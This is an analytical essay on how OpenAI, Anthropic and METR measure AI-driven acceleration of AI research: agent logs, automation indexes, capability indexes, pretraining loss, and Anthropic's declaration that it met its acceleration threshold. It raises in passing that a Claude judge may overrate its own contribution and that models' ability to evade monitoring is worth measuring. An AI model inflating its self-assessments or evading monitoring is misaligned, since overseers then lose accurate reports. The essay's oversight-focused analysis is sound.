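OpenAI's records of what agents do fit this account. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of research work, using Epoch's classification, and found that every type grew between January and August. Technical help and monitoring of training runs increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

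### Task success

Both companies use AI to judge whether agents succeed. OpenAI's classifier examines the tasks researchers gave to agents and groups them by how long a person would probably need to do them. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. But over the last six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

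OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can distort the success rate. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%, but if all the uncertain tasks failed, the true rate is 50%. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As they learn what agents do badly, they may stop assigning those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't changed.

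Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge sessions with its coding agent. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

The June article also describes an attempt to measure research judgement from past sessions. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview,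 the best of April 2026.

Anthropic had chosen moments when people went wrong. On 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong on one decision in four, Mythos Preview would do better than the researcher on roughly 31% of all decisions. At that level it could be a valuable second opinion, but a company that let it make every decision would probably do worse than if its researchers made them.

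### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI says in its September post that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a goal it set in autumn 2025 for September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

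An earlier description of the goal was more demanding. A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* describes a system that would tackle tasks of a few days "independently". The article is based on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If OpenAI meant "independently", it has since made the goal easier, because "under human direction" allows someone to step in and correct the agent.

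The intervention figure suggests that this happens often. Most successes involved a person even on tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the few days in the definition. A human intern also needs a lot of supervision, so calling the system an intern may be fair. But the claim gives little reason to expect that the system could complete a project on its own, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to do so.

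The milestone is also separate from OpenAI's safety thresholds. An intern sounds well below the mid-career research engineer in its "High" level for self-improvement.

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures, since research has many possible bottlenecks. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do will take up more of researchers' effort, and compute may limit research more than it does now. The company considers its measurements preliminary. They cover most but not all agent use, and OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It still concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", an impression it says many of its staff share.

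### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days later Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposes that developers measure how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how each company divides its compute. The R&D Automation Index is the first of these measures.

The index rates each kind of research work on a scale of automation levels (AL) that Epoch proposed. At AL0, people work without AI. AL1 and AL2 cover AI assistance, and at AL3 people and AI collaborate. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement.

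IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated its figures. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

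In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was collaboration.

An AI can "lead" a piece of work without setting the company's research agenda. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move from collaborating to leading as a point at which AI starts to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But Claude could also reach AL4 on a narrow category of work, such as keeping a set of tests up to date, while people decided everything important about the project the tests belong to.

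Any such index needs weights to set how much each category counts towards the total. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and a rare task would matter as much as one that fills most people's days. Weighting by staff hours fixes that, but people spend less time on a category once Claude leads it, so the category's weight shrinks as it becomes automated. Weighting by agent hours or tokens has the opposite bias, because a category's weight grows as agents do more of it. Changing the weights could therefore change the 26% figure substantially without any change in how Anthropic works.

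The cut-off between levels also affects the trend. Suppose many categories were near the top of AL3 in February and a modestly better model moved them just into AL4. The share of work that Claude leads would jump, even though daily work had changed only a little. The rise from under 1% to 26% is still too large to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't mean AI was contributing 26 times as much.

Claude is also the investigator and judge, so it may overrate its own part. If it does so consistently, every figure will be too high but the trend will be unaffected. A new version of the judge could change the trend as well. The records may also favour Claude, because an agent leaves a detailed log of everything it does, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch leave no record.

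Outsiders could test for such errors. 박정환 (2026) writes in the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that outside verification would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor figures like these.

### Why the two companies' numbers don't compare

The companies counted different things, so the ratios of 6 to 1 and 3.1 to 1 do not show that Anthropic's agents do about twice as much.

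| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time per unit of human time | 3.1, mid-August | 6, August | OpenAI covers its research organisation. Anthropic covers all employees but only interactive agents. |
| Task success | Rising from January to July | 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May | OpenAI counts successes that involved human intervention. Anthropic excludes sessions that needed correction. |
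| Type of work | Tokens in each phase of research | 26% of work led by Claude | OpenAI measures the volume of text. Anthropic rates how far AI is in charge. |

The definition of success can greatly change the success rate. Suppose 60 out of 100 tasks of four to eight hours succeed by OpenAI's standard, and people had to correct the agent in 35 of those. By Anthropic's standard, only 25 succeed. The companies also sort tasks differently, OpenAI by how long a person would take and Anthropic by how open-ended they are, so an outsider can't convert one rate into the other.

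Each company's figures are better for tracking that company over time, as long as its method stays the same. OpenAI's running time rose from under 1 to 3.1 in less than three months, which is a real change in how its researchers work, regardless of what the definition leaves out.

### Why activity can grow faster than progress

Agent time is an input to research, and OpenAI's progress did not triple over those months. Nobody knows how much an hour of agent time contributes. If an agent-hour contributes a tenth as much as a researcher's hour, then 3.1 agent-workdays add 31% to a researcher's output. If the two contribute equally, the same agent time adds 310%. An agent-hour also probably contributes less as a researcher starts more agents, since most people will assign the most useful jobs first.

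When agents can do a task with little staff time, companies give them more low-priority work. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* summarises an earlier staff study, which found that 27% of the work people did with Claude's help would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would be unlikely to have assigned someone to them for that long, and they probably helped customers more than they helped develop the next model.

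People also have to deal with what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Some now spend time building tools to keep track of agents. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic reported in June that code review had become a bottleneck, and that staff were coming up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Unread reports and ideas that nobody follows up add to the agents' hours and tokens without improving a model.

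Even a large gain on a real research task can have a small effect overall. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

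Estimates of uplift and progress are correspondingly lower. Kwa derived an uplift of only about 2.5x from the eightfold rise in code. METR's autumn estimate was a doubled pace, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x according to Mowshowitz.

Activity counts can also understate what AI contributes. In one case from the June article, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. A log of running time would show two hours, the same as for an agent that made no progress in that time. And if agents became better at choosing which experiments to run, a company might run fewer experiments even as its research sped up.

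## Measuring the pace of progress itself

Surveys, timed trials and agent logs describe how AI research gets done. A developer can also measure the results by scoring each new model on a common scale and checking whether scores rise faster than they did before AI helped much. This comes closest to measuring AI R&D acceleration itself, because a pointless experiment adds to an agent's running time without raising the next model's score.

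### How an index merges benchmarks

One benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. A capability index links many benchmarks into one scale, so that easy tests separate the weaker models and hard tests separate the stronger ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

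In an index of this kind, each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number α for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The model behind the index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link them. If A and B both took an easy benchmark, and B and C both took a hard one, A and C still end up on the same scale.

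The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch anchors it to reference models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130. Todd mentions that Anthropic once mistakenly anchored its own version to a later release of that model, which made its scores too high. Dividing a later slope by an earlier one cancels any error that only shifts or stretches the whole scale.

The measured pace of progress depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after. Under the formula above, the two yearly gains in capability are equal. If the difficulty of the tasks follows a bell curve instead, the second gain is 10% smaller than the first. If the benchmark has a long tail of very hard tasks (a Cauchy distribution), the second gain is about twice the first.

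Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI, probably from a larger set of benchmarks that includes internal ones. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. The best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's index depends more on mathematics at the top end. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on AECI. Outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, which also covers OpenAI's and Google's models, and found it roughly on trend.

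### Finding a break in the trend

To estimate an acceleration, analysts can fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If b₁ is the yearly rise in the index before the break and b₂ the yearly rise after it, then

acceleration = b₂ / b₁

A bent line always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore fits several candidate curves, such as a straight line and one that keeps steepening, to part of the data and compares how well each predicts the remaining scores.

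A doubling in the pace of progress takes time to detect, even with perfect access. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the trend through Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 AECI points a year, based on eight models. If the pace doubled from that level, the index would be only 2.3 points above the old line after two months and 6.8 points above it after six. If individual scores are off by about two points, a company that sees every internal result still needs several months to recognise the change. There is also an earlier delay, because a model that makes researchers faster does not raise the slope until they finish other models with its help.

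A one-time jump can look like a faster trend at first. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months ahead of schedule, but that Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. If progress had jumped by 5.8 points and then continued at the old pace, the gain over the first year would be 19.4 points, or 1.43 times the usual amount, and over two years the ratio would fall to 1.21. A lasting doubling of the pace would keep the ratio at 2, so only results from later models can distinguish the two cases.

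The measured speedup depends as much on the baseline as on the recent scores. Suppose the index rose at 16 points a year for eight months, then at 12 points a year for the next twelve, and now rises at 26. The current pace is 1.9 times the average for the whole earlier period (13.6 points a year), 2.2 times the pace of the twelve-month stretch, and 1.6 times the pace of the first eight months. If the baseline is too recent, AI may already have been helping during it, in which case the ratio leaves out part of AI's effect.

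### What METR found at Anthropic

METR applied this method to Anthropic with far more access than outsiders normally get, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says they also saw measurements from several stages of training, along with Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

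Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

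METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its figures differ a good deal by method:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
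| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The main figure means that Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one. Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how difficult the tasks in each benchmark are. Changing the assumption about difficulty moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, progress would have barely accelerated. The index alone therefore supports the view that progress sped up, but it can't show that the pace doubled.

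METR gets a lower figure when it includes all developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of its recent rise only corrects the error, which would suggest a figure nearer 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that comparing them distorts its trend, in which case the figure could still be 1.9. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the later increase, and Todd had already suggested in the spring that the company might just be catching up.

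The overall judgement also drew on evidence besides AECI, much of it not public. Most of the team, though not all, settled on about double. They were judging progress on well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

The interviews suggest one way AI could have produced such a change. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. METR also saw that Anthropic's twelvefold productivity figure came from informal Slack polls about its most capable internal model, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

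### What unreleased models add

Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. But when METR added Anthropic's newer internal models, those models continued above the old trend. That is hard to explain with a single jump, and it makes a lasting change in slope more plausible.

The estimate changed less than its interpretation did. Mowshowitz compares METR's 1.9 with a figure of about 1.7 in an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, its smaller line. Anthropic had thus been calculating the slope ratio in its release assessments for some time, and their readers could already see signs of acceleration. But people inside the company could see earlier whether the faster pace was lasting.

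METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. If an analyst used those dates for internal models but release dates for public ones, the internal models would appear too early by the usual gap between staff access and release. With Mythos Preview's gap of at least six weeks, a year of progress would appear to take about ten and a half months, making an unchanged pace look 13% faster. That could account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but not for a doubling. Dating every model by staff access avoids the problem.

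An index can also underrate a model built mainly for internal research, as thezvi suspects of Model 2. If Model 2 speeds up research considerably, most of the effect on the index will come through its successors.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A steeper line shows that progress became faster but doesn't identify the cause, so METR separately estimated AI's share. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the number, and one researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

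The 80% refers to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the index first began to rise faster. Hiring and catching up with rivals are both candidates. One average slope for the whole year can't show how the mix of causes changed, because the index could rise at a steady rate while AI's contribution gradually grew and the others shrank.

METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. Compute was already growing during the baseline period, so its growth would have had to speed up greatly to explain a change in pace. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, doubling the pace of overall progress through compute alone would require compute to grow 27-fold in a year. METR reviewed Anthropic's training compute, so it could check directly for a change on that scale.

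This matters because Todd had considered compute one of the two most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not have kept increasing the size of its models at that rate.

Ruling out training compute does not leave AI as the only possible cause of faster progress. A company can also speed up because it hires well, gives researchers more chips for experiments, or finds a new training method that brings quick gains for a year. METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish to weigh these explanations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

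The 80% can be combined with the doubling to estimate AI's own effect. If causes multiply, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is close to the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The result depends on both guesses:

- If the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, an 80% share leaves AI with a factor of 1.23.
- If the overall pace is three times the old one, the same share gives 2.4.
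- If the pace has doubled but AI accounts for only half of the change, its factor is 1.41.

Even the lowest of these would be a real acceleration, and the higher ones imply a much larger rise in researchers' output.

Lifland and colleagues also tried adding the assumption that AI's effect in May 2026 was 1.2, which would mean that most of the increase came within about six months. Such a rapid change would be hard to see in an index, because a slope estimated from October 2025 onwards would average it with the slower months before it, and a slope estimated only from May would be based on very few models.

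### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

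According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help rival companies move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, made a similar argument but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was hard to say by how much. The concern about rivals is reasonable because a competitor that knew roughly how much each new algorithm helped, for example, would know where to direct its own research.

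But an outsider would also need those estimates to check the attribution. If Anthropic's new algorithms had all come from projects in which agents did most of the work, that would support crediting AI with a high share. If most had come from one new team working in much the old way, hiring would be the better explanation. The public AECI trend would look the same in both cases.

Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different figure from the same material. For now, METR says, readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften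 its criticism.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out details about how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It said the research was significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in it and thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold.

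### Benchmarks, tuning and earlier accelerations

Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and AI companies can train on these far more easily than on open-ended work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from benchmarks with records of AI use at OpenAI and Google. When models have to succeed 80% of the time, the projected task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times those Google observes.

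A constant gap of this kind would not affect an estimate of acceleration, because if real ability were always a fixed number of index points lower, neither slope would change and nor would their ratio. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and that the tasks OpenAI's models can handle in practice lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. If that happened at Anthropic too, AECI would overstate how fast its models were becoming more useful. However, Naam's figures come from other companies and from projections of task length instead of AECI. They also depend on which jobs employees choose to give to agents.

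The same reasoning applies to tuning. If a developer has always tuned its models for benchmarks to the same degree, its scores are inflated but their slope is roughly right. The slope is wrong only if the amount of tuning changes. This could affect AECI because Anthropic both trains the models and chooses the tests. METR's reading that Anthropic tunes less than other developers suggests that its scores are less inflated, but does not show that the amount of tuning stayed the same after October 2025.

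METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models scoring close to the maximum. Under the index formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can change a model's capability score considerably. Replacing old tests with harder ones restores some precision, but the later part of the trend is then based on different tasks from the earlier part.

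A more basic objection is that progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including ECI and METR's time horizon. It dated the faster trend to early 2024 and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools made a difference to researchers. Popst suspects that developers are rapidly scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, in which case the gains would slow once those methods consumed a large part of the budget.

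METR's choice of baseline partly answers this objection. The baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the faster period, and the doubling comes on top of that. Compared with the pace before 2024, Anthropic's current pace would look more than three times as fast. But a new training method can still speed up progress without any automation of research. This could have happened again in late 2025, and METR suspects something similar did. Whether it also explains the pace in 2026 depends on the attribution evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

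### Perplexity as another yardstick

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict text, so developers should track how well they predict it. The measure applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Testers show it text it has not seen, note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

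loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, while a loss of 0.69 means about 50%.

Loss is useful for detecting acceleration inside a company because a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before staff have used the model or anyone has prepared it for release. There are no tasks to grade and no maximum benchmark score to reach. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

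Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss results for models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to them and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the old pace, going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.69 would have taken more than eight years. At the new pace, it takes about 14 months.

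The factor of 7.1 does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because pretraining loss does not reflect much of the progress developers made in 2024 and 2025. That progress came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises solving problems and is rewarded for success. The earlier slope is therefore low, and almost any improvement in pretraining produces a large ratio.

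Four OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show how far loss and capability can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. If AI sped up only a company's work on reinforcement learning, pretraining loss might not change.

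Comparisons between companies are harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, but each company also tests on its own private code. Kaplan therefore considers the slopes comparable but not the levels.

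Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan objects that a company could change its number by adjusting its training or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to make progress. He would use loss alongside measures of overall capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

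## How Anthropic declared its threshold met without a model that met it

Anthropic sets its acceleration threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress. By the summer of 2026 its private estimates were close to that, and in August it told the public that it had not yet reached the threshold. In November it told investors that it had, one day after judging that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

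### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

The risk report of 14 August describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By then, tests of research tasks no longer registered improvements, so the judgement depended more on the pace of progress. METR had asked for better evidence of that pace in its May review of the February report, recommending that Anthropic publish more leading indicators, which are measures that move before a finished model's benchmark scores do. According to Zinner, the August report put the acceleration suggested by leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2".

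Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If that is right, someone watching only the pace would not have noticed when AI became a key factor, because the speed-up had already begun without it.

The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, since "less than two" could also mean 1.2, and a reader who prepared for 1.2 would be badly unprepared for 1.97.

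The estimates were also too rough to settle whether the factor exceeded two. Suppose the uncertainty around 1.97 was proportionally as wide as the confidence interval METR later gave for its main benchmark estimate (1.5 to 2.8). The chance that the true factor exceeded two would then be about 46%, compared with about 15% for an estimate of 1.7. At 1.97, "not yet" would therefore be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the public wording did not indicate this.

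METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that, according to the same review, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR therefore objected to how firmly Anthropic had said no, but did not claim that the answer was wrong. It also agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so a company that crosses it has reason to expect faster acceleration later, even if its current models could not cause a catastrophe.

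Despite the August finding, Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios, which also reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research.

### System cards from July to the autumn

Anthropic was also assessing individual models for release. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model about as good at AI research as Mythos 5. It also judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not meet the threshold. In the 1 September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and said acceleration was in line with current trends.

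That last phrase is less reassuring than it sounds, because if progress is already nearly twice as fast as it used to be, a model exactly on the trend line keeps it at that pace. Checking each model against the latest trend can reveal a sudden jump, but if the trend steepens a little with every model, no single card will show anything unusual.

Mowshowitz reports that two autumn cards estimated the speed-up. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, put it at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Anthropic probably had not slowed down since July, although the July figure was 1.97. "At least 1.5" is compatible with 1.97, and an estimate based on finished models will normally trail one based on leading indicators. But someone who relied on the cards would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold in September than the company had privately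 judged itself to be in August.

Anthropic's leaders were more open about the general direction. Brinsa notes that when Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September, the first concern he named was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

### Three versions of the prospectus

That autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form contains a prospectus describing the company's business and the risks to investors. Securities law makes the company liable for misleading statements and for omitting important facts, so its lawyers have good reason to mention a risk even when they are unsure of it. The Commission does not vouch for the form's accuracy.

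Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compared what Anthropic told investors about acceleration in the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In the second, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

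Anthropic's admission that it missed a past acceleration is unusually direct evidence for a lag, because Anthropic has the best view of its own research. But Anthropic does not identify the acceleration. If it means the 2025 speed-up, which it attributes mainly to causes other than AI, then it was slow to notice a change in its own pace but not necessarily AI's part in it. Even in that case, Anthropic could miss another acceleration in the same way.

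### Cotra's reading of 6 November

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace, which found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI now accounted for most of the increase. The next day, Cotra compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy. She judged that the findings met the policy's conditions on pace and cause, and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

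Her argument about the cause is strong. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess of about 80% easily meets that standard. Another criterion is whether continuing the trend would probably bring greater acceleration, and METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent it.

The doubling is harder to establish. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models. METR warned that the earlier period may have included an unusually slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 15% above the average, METR's factor of 2 falls to about 1.74. METR also said a factor of 1.3 would not have surprised it. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but what METR published is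 also consistent with Anthropic not quite having doubled its pace.

### Mythos 5.2 and the determination

On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In the system card, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Anthropic promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

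Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the card's decision on biological weapons and, tentatively, its judgement on misalignment. He rejected its decision on automated research and accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers, given that METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times only days before. He thinks Anthropic makes most such decisions by feel, seeing that the new model scores a little higher than the last and deciding whether that is enough. In his view this usually produces good decisions, but it did not in this case.

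The acceleration threshold is hard to apply to a single model, partly because it describes how fast a company is progressing. An assessor could ask whether progress had doubled while staff were using Mythos 5.2, but a few weeks or months of use would be too short to tell. Or the assessor could ask whether a company with Mythos 5.2 and nothing better would eventually progress twice as fast, which requires a forecast. Anthropic could sensibly have answered no to the first question and been unsure about the second.

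Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 10 November. According to Zinner, it states that Anthropic has determined that it meets the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic also removed an earlier sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but did not name a model that does.

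The system card and the filing can both be right. Suppose a company's pace rises steadily over a year, from 1.2 times the old rate to 2.4 times. Over that year it makes 1.8 times the normal progress, so its finished models do not show a doubling. But if the pace stays at 2.4, the next year's models will. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it observes or expects, so it could properly declare the threshold met at the end of the first year.

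This is a sensible rule for a quantity that is slow to measure. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and a company that waits for these indicators will decide after much of the acceleration has happened.

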